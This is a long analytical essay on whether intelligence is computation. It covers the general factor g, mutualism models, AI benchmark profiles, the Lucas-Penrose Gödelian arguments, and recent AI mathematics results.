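The argument moves from brilliance to intelligence by assuming that brilliance is just a large amount of intelligence. Graham denies this. He thinks Einstein was special because he had important new ideas, not because he was very smart, as most people would say. Einstein had to be smart to have those ideas, Graham says, but universities are full of smart people who don't achieve very much. He asks readers whether they would rather be really smart but discover nothing, or be less smart but discover many new things. He would choose the second, and he expects that they would too.

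Graham's other ingredients include an obsessive interest in a subject, independence of mind and skill in writing, since some ideas only come to people as they write. He admits that these aren't sharply separate from intelligence, because he would hesitate to call anyone smart who couldn't think independently. Similarly, Sternberg found in 1985 that people's ideas of intelligence, creativity and wisdom overlapped but were distinct.

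A defender of the identity claim can accept much of this. An obsessive interest may work like extra computation, since someone who thinks about a problem every day for ten years gets further than an equally able colleague who spends a weekend on it. Graham's choice also shows what people *value*, perhaps discoveries, but doesn't settle what they mean by "smart". It still weakens the first premise. If we call Einstein brilliant mainly for his ideas, and intelligence was only part of what produced them, his brilliance is a poor guide to what intelligence is.

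Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, would rather talk about *educability* than intelligence. In the interview *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?*, he calls notions like smartness and intelligence "almost like nonsense", because people recognise them in many ways that can contradict one another. Educability has three parts: learning from experience, chaining together what one has learned, and taking in knowledge through instruction. Valiant thinks this combination, more than intelligence, allowed human beings to build civilisations, since nobody has time to repeat every experiment. It also leaves people open to propaganda, because they absorb what others tell them far more easily than they can check it.

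Valiant rejects the third premise because he doesn't think the clear cases have any one thing in common. He doesn't dispute the second. He studies the mind as a computer scientist would, by asking what is easy and what is hard for a brain to compute, and he expects that people can make machines educable too. His proposal replaces the word "intelligence" but keeps the computational approach, and it accounts for Dase fairly well. Although Dase could multiply fast, six weeks of lessons taught him almost nothing, so he had very little of the third part of educability.

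## Whether intelligence is one quantity

The identity claim treats intelligence as something that people, animals and machines have in degrees. Some philosophers and psychologists deny that it is a single quantity. Dase, for example, could multiply 100-digit numbers but couldn't follow a proof in Euclid. Asking how intelligent he was may be like asking how big a country is without saying whether "big" means area or population.

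### Objections to a single scale

Arnold (2026) interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*. Crane thinks that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". In his view, intelligence isn't thinking itself, because people can think unintelligently. To call someone's thinking intelligent is to judge that she thinks well, and what counts as thinking well depends on the context. Crane mentions people who reason poorly in mathematics but are very good at understanding others. He accepts that there are real questions about human cognitive capacities, but he denies that intelligence in general has a hidden nature that researchers could discover and then program. He also denies that a single scale could rank everything from a bacterium to a leading philosopher, and he concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

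An evaluative word can still refer to something measurable. Calling a car "efficient" is praise, and engineers measure its efficiency in kilometres per litre. Crane's point about context is stronger. If a woman is good at algebra and her brother is good with people, we can't say who is more intelligent until we decide how much weight to give each skill. Legg and Hutter's single score gives every environment a weight, but Crane could call those weights a stipulation, as he does with IQ tests.

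The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that exploring, exploiting and caring are different capacities that can interfere with each other. A child who explores a new radio by pressing every button learns what the buttons do but hears very little music, while her father, who only wants the news, presses the one button he knows. Caring serves someone else's goals. A mother could tie her son's shoelaces in five seconds, but she spends ten minutes letting him try. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports Gopnik's view that children's fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners, and that similar limits apply to machines. She calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

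If these capacities compete for the same time and brain, no limited system can be the best possible at all of them. But one person could still be better than another at every one. A family must choose whether to spend each pound on its house or its car, yet rich families tend to have both bigger houses and better cars. So trade-offs within each mind don't prevent abilities from being correlated across people.

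A scale also depends on what its makers leave out. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer. By that definition, a machine could approach "general" intelligence without being able to fold a shirt or calm a frightened toddler.

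Ranking people by intelligence also has an ugly history in eugenics. Alfred Binet, who published the first practical intelligence test in 1905, wanted to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he warned that his scale did not measure intelligence as a ruler measures length. Lewis Terman adapted the test for Americans and hoped it would help stop "feeble-minded" people from having children. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whose test result gave her a mental age of nine. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of AGI has inherited some of the eugenicists' ideals.

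This history can't settle whether mental abilities share a common factor, because people can put a real pattern to cruel use. But it is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims that one inborn quality causes test scores because they are correlated, or that people who score higher are more valuable.

### How factor analysis extracts g

In 1904 Charles Spearman found from school grades that children who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in many populations and with many kinds of test. Spearman attributed it to a general factor, *g*.

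An invented example with three tests shows how the method works. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Suppose the tests are correlated only because each is related to g. We call a test's correlation with g its *loading*. The correlation between two tests must then equal the product of their loadings. To find the loading of vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with the other two tests and divide by the correlation between those two: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles, and 0.8 × 0.7 equals 0.56, the correlation between vocabulary and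 arithmetic. The square of a test's loading is also the share of its variation that g accounts for, which is 64 percent for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic and 36 for puzzles, or about half on average.

Three tests can't show that the supposition is true, because we can nearly always find three loadings to fit three correlations. A fourth test can provide evidence against it. If the new test has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the others must be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the measured correlations may be different. When two tests correlate more strongly than their loadings on g imply, perhaps because both require a lot of reading, researchers add a narrower factor for what they share. Psychologists arrived at the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory this way. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and processing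 speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

The evidence for g as a statistical pattern, reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), is strong. Independently constructed sets of tests produce g-factors that correlate with one another at above 0.95, and g predicts school results, job performance and health. It is much harder to say what g is. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes how people came to see it as a single, innate cause of differences in scores, but the arithmetic above does not identify a cause.

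### One factor from many mechanisms

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, distinguish factors that cause the measurements from factors that only summarize them. A factor analysis of readings from several thermometers will find one factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also sums up many figures in one number, but it doesn't cause any company's success. They argue that after a century of research there is no agreement on where g comes from, so we shouldn't assume that it causes test scores as temperature causes thermometer readings.

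Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that g could appear without any general ability. Suppose a mind consists of 10,000 small processes, and that skill at one is unrelated to skill at another. A vocabulary test draws on 6,400 of them at random, an arithmetic test on 4,900 and a puzzle test on 3,600. On average, the vocabulary and arithmetic tests will share 3,136 processes. If every process matters equally, the correlation between these two tests is this overlap divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which is 0.56. The other two pairs of tests have correlations of 0.48 and 0.42. The table is the same as before, but here g reflects only the overlap between the tests.

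Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests, which should draw on few processes, have high loadings. They also objected that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and leaves the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

A different explanation comes from *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006), which borrows its mathematics from ecology. In this *mutualism* model, abilities start out separate but help one another to grow, as when a child with a large vocabulary follows explanations more easily and so learns to reason better. Each ability grows slowly at first, then faster, and eventually levels off. The level it finally reaches is

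xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the limit it would have reached by itself (which depends on genes and environment), and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the other abilities.

Two hypothetical girls, Anna and Beth, each have two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each ability adds 0.3 of its own level to the other. An ability's limit is the level it would reach without this addition. Anna's limit is 10 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning, and Beth's is 6 for both. Anna's vocabulary settles at about 13.0 and her reasoning at 9.9, while Beth reaches 8.6 in each. Anna ends up the better reasoner although her limit for reasoning is the same as Beth's. In a large population whose limits for the two abilities were equally variable and unrelated, the final levels would have a correlation of about 0.55.

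If all the abilities help one another equally, this model and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same pattern of scores, so test results from a single day can't distinguish between them. Researchers have therefore followed people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data from 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a model based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times.

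This is good evidence that the two abilities help each other, but it doesn't rule out a common cause that also acts on both. Gilles Gignac has objected that g is stable from the age of three, when the abilities should have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan dispute his main premise. Van der Maas and colleagues also accept that a general cause, overlapping processes and mutual help could all play a part.

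### What g leaves out about each mind

Factor analysis uses only the differences between people. If everyone had the same ability to recognise a chair, that ability would add nothing to g, however much computation it took. Similarly, a survey of what makes some cars faster than others would not mention wheels, since all cars have them. We may therefore learn a lot from g about why one person scores higher than another, but almost nothing about how either of them thinks.

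*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the general factor found between people also appears within each person. Over about six months, 101 young adults did nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 days. If a single ability underlay all the tasks and varied from day to day, a person who did better than usual on one task should also have done better on the others that day. The researchers found a general factor within individuals, but it was much less prominent than the one between people, and its pattern varied from person to person.

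Despite this result, g could still be a cause of differences between people. Genes and schooling could raise all of someone's abilities together, and neither changes much from day to day. But we can't infer the structure of a mind from correlations among people. The computational view is a claim about what goes on in each mind, so g neither conflicts with it nor supports it much.

### Profiles of AI systems

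McCarthy noted in 2007 that intelligence tests that work for people may not work for machines. A child's ability to repeat a long list of digits correlates with her other mental abilities, but even a very limited computer can repeat digits easily. A machine's score on one test may therefore not predict its scores on the others.

One solution is to test each ability separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten categories based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10 points. It leaves out physical skills in order to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". It gives two of OpenAI's models the following scores.

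| Category | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so these figures describe the models of 2025. The profile of scores is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but could form no new lasting memories, and a person with that combination would be a rare neurological patient.

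The total also depends on how we combine the categories. If we add the scores, a system with 5 points in every category and one with 10 points in five of them and none in the rest both get 50. If we took the geometric mean, by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, the first system would still average 5 out of 10, but the second would get 0. GPT-5 would also get 0, because it scored 0 for memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares models under a range of such averages. It argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and that a serious deficiency in one usually harms a person's overall functioning.

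*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares systems with a sample of people on ten faculties, and distinguishes a system that falls below the human median on some of them from one that beats the median on all ten. But researchers must still give each system a single score for each faculty, such as reasoning. If a machine can be good at deduction but bad at planning, they must decide how much each counts toward its reasoning score, just as they would have to weigh the ten faculties to produce one score for intelligence.

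### Is there a g for machines?

AI models' scores on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. Earlier results were mixed. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one analysis of 29 models found several factors, the largest of which accounted for only 33 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared, while another found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in scores.

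Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the main component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 60 percent in typical human tests. Such figures depend partly on the method. Krakauer used principal components, which also capture some of the variation specific to each test. In the three-test example above, this method would give 66 percent instead of 50. Later models are also better at nearly everything, which is a bigger reason for caution. When Krakauer allowed for release dates, the 90 percent figure fell to 77 percent.

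He also thinks the common component has weakened as companies have begun to specialise. It accounted for 92 percent among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent among those from the following six months. But each figure comes from only seven models, and he describes his conclusions as provisional. He also could not confirm that a second component had appeared.

Krakauer also infers that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because after he removed the main component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This looks like a mistake, because his main component is close to a plain average of the five scores. If we subtract the average of five scores from each of them, the remainders must add up to zero, so they will have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there is no trade-off.

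A common factor among models would be as hard to interpret as g. Companies train newer models with more computation and on overlapping collections of text, so the factor may partly measure how much a company spent. In *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?*, van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson (2021) imagine the same analysis for the many versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They expect a general factor to appear, and ask whether it would represent one source of strength, such as computing speed, or only summarize the combined effect of many parts. With chess programs, at least, researchers could find out by changing one part at a time.

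### A loose measure, like physical strength

If intelligence is several capacities rather than one quantity, the claim that it is computation becomes a set of claims, one for each capacity. Doing sums, reading faces and planning a journey might all be computation, even if they use three unrelated algorithms. Someone could also accept the claim for sums and reject it for faces. McCarthy's definition is compatible with this, since he expected intelligence to involve many mechanisms and to vary in kind as well as degree. But no single number could rank every possible system unless someone chose how to weight the capacities.

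*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) replies that a word can be useful without naming one mechanism, and compares intelligence with physical strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother, because he would beat her at lifting, wrestling and anything else we might reasonably mean by strength. But if Tyson is a better boxer than Arnold Schwarzenegger and Schwarzenegger lifts more, there may be no answer to which of them is stronger. The word is still useful because people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others. The grip strengths of people's two hands correlate at 0.76, and verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. The essay says we could fairly drop the word "strength" if arm strength didn't predict grip strength or fighting ability.

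This is a good defence of ordinary talk about people, and it also justifies single-number measures of AI models for limited purposes. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index on which the highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Someone who wants to know how fast models in general are improving can use such an index as an economist uses a price index, without believing that it measures a single underlying property. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) rightly objects, though, to treating benchmark results as proof that one model is simply "more intelligent" than another.

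A loose measure is useful because it lets us guess untested abilities from tested ones, but this works only among things whose abilities are correlated in the same way. An employer who learns that an applicant is excellent at mathematics can safely assume that she will remember tomorrow what he tells her today. GPT-5's profile shows that the same assumption isn't safe for a machine. Comparisons across species, or between people and machines, therefore need the profile as well as the total.

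Some of these comparisons don't need a scale. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten categories, so it ranks higher whatever weights we choose. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can lead another in this way over every computable environment, but one can over a short list of things that people care about. So Crane is too quick to infer from the lack of a scale that superintelligence is impossible. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a hypothetical system that reaches the 99th percentile of human performance on all ten of the paper's faculties. A system that surpassed every human on all ten would be superintelligent in a clear sense. Crane could still object that somebody had to choose the ten faculties, and that a machine might lead on all of them and be no use at comforting a friend.

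## Whether mathematical insight and originality go beyond any algorithm

Critics have tried to prove that people can do something in mathematics that no program could. Mathematics is a hard case for them, because so much of it consists of following exact rules that it ought to be one of the easiest parts of intelligence to explain as computation. A successful proof would refute the simulation claim. It would also refute the identity claim, provided the Church-Turing thesis is right about the limits of computation. Rapaport based his case that cognition is computable partly on the lack of any such proof that logicians accept. The best-known attempt starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

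### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms (starting assumptions) and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is one example. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check a proof without understanding it. A machine can also print every provable statement by running through all possible lists of lines and keeping the ones that pass the check.

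Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove every truth about whole numbers.

- Give every formula and every proof a code number. Whether proof number 5,000 proves formula number 70 is then a question about two numbers, and a calculation can settle it, just as a calculation can settle whether 70 divides 5,000.
- Use the code to build a sentence of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. English allows a similar trick without the word "this": "has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation. That sentence describes a sentence, which turns out to be itself.
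- Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm by calculation that it was a proof of G. The system would then have proved both G and the opposite of G, which makes it inconsistent.
- So if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

This is the first incompleteness theorem, and it applies to any system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The system can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

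Adding G as a new axiom only produces a new system with another G. But a stronger system can prove what a weaker one can't. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a series of increasingly strong systems. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on.

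### The Lucas-Penrose argument

In *Minds, machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds cannot be explained as machines. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of this argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine is an exact model of a mathematician's ability, so that it produces all the statements of arithmetic that she can establish and no others.
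2. The machine follows fixed rules, so its output is what some formal system S can prove.
3. The mathematician is consistent, so S is consistent.
4. S therefore has a sentence G that is true but that S can't prove.
5. The mathematician can see that G is true.
6. So she can do something the machine can't, and it is not an exact model of her.

For any machine proposed as a model of the mind, Lucas said he would look for the Gödel sentence G that the machine cannot prove. He did not claim that people are better than machines at everything. Penrose went further and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer could simulate, probably a quantum one.

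### Whether mathematicians know they are consistent

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own G. Lucas therefore needs the mathematician to be consistent. He also needs her to know that she is, because Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, which S can prove too.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports Lucas's reply that people's inconsistencies are mistakes and not settled policy. He argued that people who notice that they have contradicted themselves take something back, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both statements, along with any other statement, however false. The article also gives two objections. A machine's contradiction could lie so deep in its assumptions that ordinary reasoning never reaches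 it, and its designers could give it a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

Lucas also suggested that people must assume their own consistency in order to think at all. Perhaps they do, but they may still be inconsistent.

Mathematicians have relied on faulty reasoning without noticing. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set theory that Bertrand Russell showed to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) says that such errors are correctable and that he is concerned with what mathematicians can perceive in principle. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, all of science would collapse.

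That threat is weaker than it sounds, because science needs only a small part of mathematics. The logician Solomon Feferman reports in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that all the mathematics scientists apply can apparently be carried out in a system as safe as Peano arithmetic. The argument about minds requires the consistency of everything a mathematician could ever come to accept, which may include axioms about enormous infinite sets. A mathematician can be sure that arithmetic is consistent without being sure that this much larger body of mathematics is.

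Alan Turing raised the issue before Lucas did. In a 1947 lecture he said that a machine can't be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible, but that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a fallible machine can be. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) added that people often give wrong answers too, and that catching out one machine is a "petty triumph" over that machine alone, since others may be cleverer.

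This reply is strong because hardly anyone who thinks that intelligence is computation also thinks that it never errs. A program could, for example, accept the G of any system in which nobody has found a contradiction after a century of use. It would occasionally be wrong, but logicians' confidence in their own systems rests partly on the same sort of evidence. Gödel's theorem limits only what a system can prove without contradicting itself, so it doesn't restrict which truths a fallible program may come to believe.

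McCarthy pointed out in reply to Penrose that people have no guarantee of success in mathematics either. One of his examples is the problem of deciding whether an equation with several unknowns has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide this for every such equation, though people often solve particular cases. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 has no solution, because a cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of these remainders can combine to leave 4. Nobody knew whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 had a solution until 2019, when a huge computer search found one with 17-digit numbers. A person with a method that worked for every such equation could do something no program can, but nobody has such a method.

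### Whether they could recognise their own system

The mathematician needs a complete description of S to write down G. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that if a person is a formal system, that system is probably far too complicated for her to understand. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help her.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, explains why the argument still fails if the mathematician has outside help. Gödel's theorem limits what S can prove from its own resources. If a brain scan and a team of logicians convinced the mathematician that she was S and that S was consistent, she would be relying on evidence from outside S, and a machine could accept G on the same evidence. If people are consistent machines, we should expect them to be able to prove "if S is consistent, then G is true" but not that S is consistent, and everything mathematicians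 have done is compatible with that.

Penrose argued that the mathematician could tell that S was reliable just by reading it. She would find each axiom true and each rule valid, since mathematicians don't depend on rules they find dubious. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a whole brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert it into one with the same output, but the resulting "rules" might be about as complicated as the brain. The mathematician could use such a rule all her life and still be unable to judge whether it was valid if shown it.

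Penrose accepts that an algorithm of this sort is logically possible, but he finds it far-fetched. It would have to handle questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and answering those did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. It is plausible that selection favoured a general capacity, but that capacity could be computational too. Our ancestors had no use for reading either, but abilities they had for other purposes were enough for it.

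If a mathematician can assert a truth that a machine can't, that may not show much about their relative abilities. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley made up the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." The sentence is true because Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but nobody would conclude from this that their minds are of a higher kind than his.

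A machine can also imitate Lucas's recipe. Its programmer can have it add its own G as an axiom, then the G of the enlarged system, and so on without end. Lucas replied that a machine with this routine has yet another G, which isn't on the infinite list. The programmer can add that one too and continue past infinity, but each new stage needs a notation for how far the process has gone. Feferman confirms that no algorithm fixed in advance can cover all the stages. This helps Lucas only if people can continue where every algorithm fails, and David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had given no reason to think they can. Lucas answered that he needs only one truth that the machine cannot prove. He is right, but he has to be able to find that truth for the machine that models him.

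### What Gödel concluded

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a lecture on 26 December 1951. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose an ideal mathematician, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention, can prove exactly what some machine can prove. By Gödel's theorem, there is a truth that the machine can't prove, so she can't prove it either. Gödel said that such a mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning" and might mistake this inability for boundlessness.

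Lucas later named Gödel among those who had put forward the argument against machine minds. Gödel believed its conclusion, since he thought human reason could in principle settle every mathematical question. But according to Koellner, Gödel didn't think he could prove the conclusion without first resolving the paradoxes about concepts such as truth.

Koellner tests the claims by writing down rules for an ideal mathematician who knows every logical truth, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. She draws every consequence of what she knows, is never wrong, and knows that she knows whatever she knows. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these rules, together with arithmetic and some uncontroversial principles about truth. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the same assumptions don't imply that her mind is not a machine.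 Lucas would therefore need a further assumption, although the rules already give the mathematician powers that nobody has. Krajewski (2020) also concludes in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem* that Gödel's theorems alone don't show that the mind is not a machine.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's 1994 book also contains an argument that doesn't require the mathematician to inspect her own system. Chalmers thought most commentators had missed it. His simplified version goes roughly like this.

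1. The mathematician supposes that her powers of reasoning are exactly those of some formal system F.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. On this supposition, F is sound too. So is F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F, since adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound.
3. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ can't prove that sentence.
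5. But she reached it using only her own powers and the supposition that she is F, and F′ contains both.
6. This is a contradiction, so she is not F, whatever system F may be.

Chalmers takes the argument seriously but thinks that it rejects the wrong assumption. The contradiction comes from the mathematician's certainty that she is sound, meaning that she has no false beliefs, and it arises whether or not she is a machine. Let H be the sentence "she does not believe H". If she believed H, it would be false, and she would have a false belief. She is certain that she has none, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But that conclusion is H itself, so she now believes it. Chalmers concludes that people may well be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt.

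Penrose replies that the puzzle disappears if we restrict her certainty to statements that a particular computation never stops. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will, as far as anyone knows, run forever. H is not such a statement. Penrose imagines a being that asserts these non-stopping statements exactly when they are true, and points out that it could trust itself without contradiction.

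He also says that this being is not a computer, and the restriction doesn't help if the being is a computer. "F′ is consistent" is itself a statement that a computation never stops, namely a search through the proofs of F′ for a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, F′ can't prove this statement if it is true. Someone who believes that she is a machine therefore has to give up certainty about her own soundness, even for statements of this restricted kind, but she can still believe that she is a machine. To rule out that response, Penrose would need separate evidence that people have such certainty, and the cases of Frege and Kempe give reason to doubt that they do.

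Logicians have since tried to state the argument exactly. It seems to need a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, and such notions easily lead to paradox. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument's premises are inconsistent if this notion is unrestricted, and that the usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or bring in further presuppositions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, analyses the argument in a system designed to handle this kind of truth. The argument is invalid in that system, which can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's conclusion. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by exploiting a pathological feature of the theory.

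Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he writes that Penrose's case does nothing to strengthen that opinion. His review doesn't discuss the second argument, but it lists a series of technical slips, such as using "sound" sometimes for systems that prove no false statement of the never-stops kind and sometimes for systems that prove no false statement at all. Feferman doesn't think the slips are fatal in themselves. He objects more to Penrose's reliance on Platonism, the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us, which few philosophers of mathematics accept. Penrose suggests that we recognise a system as sound by seeing that it is true of these objects. Feferman replies that logicians can often justify confidence in a system by reducing its consistency to that of another system they have better reason to trust.

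Feferman's own doubts about computation come from how mathematicians work. They find proofs through rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, with no formula for success, rather than by trying every possible proof. This is a fair description, but a program needn't try every proof either. Chess programs follow an algorithm at each step, even though they have no formula that guarantees a win from every position. The lack of a formula for mathematical discovery therefore leaves open whether discovery is computation. The way to find out is to see what mathematics programs can discover.

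### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing asked how anyone can be certain that their original work didn't just come from what they were taught or from following well-known general principles. To the objection that machines never surprise people, he replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Gödel's proof is a counterexample, because the rules of the systems he studied had been in print for years before he showed what followed from them.

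Surprise is too easy a test of originality, though. A shopkeeper who has added up his takings wrongly will be surprised when a pocket calculator gives the right total. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolgirl who notices for herself that adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had an original idea, even though the ancient Greeks knew it. Historical novelty isn't enough to make an idea important, either. Nobody has ever multiplied most pairs of 50-digit numbers, but doing so wouldn't produce important ideas. An idea changes a field only if other people find it worth building on. Graham meant this kind of novelty when he said that Einstein's new ideas mattered more than his being very smart.

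Programs have produced some novelty of this kind. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo played a 37th move that commentators at first took for a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals later studied the program's play for new ideas. Its programmers were much weaker players and could not have ordered that move, only the training that led to it. If Lovelace's remark means only that people wrote the procedure, it is true of AlphaGo, but it doesn't show that the move was unoriginal.

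### Mathematics and research in 2026

Recent results in mathematics are evidence about originality, but they don't affect the argument from Gödel's theorem. A consistent program that had proved every known theorem would still have its own Gödel sentence G, which it could not prove.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains for testing AI models. When Epoch introduced Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised set of 43 problems. According to the report, the model then solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected errors in many of the problems in the meantime, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is still very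 large. However, mathematicians had chosen the problems and already knew the answers, so the solutions could have been new only to the model.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. They are better evidence of originality, because their results are presented as new to everyone. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even a successful check shows only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. Mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement matches the result in the manuscript, and decide whether the result matters. They have had very little time to do either. If even a few of the results are correct and new, machines can originate mathematics in Boden's historical sense. Whether any of them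 changes a field depends on what mathematicians do with it.

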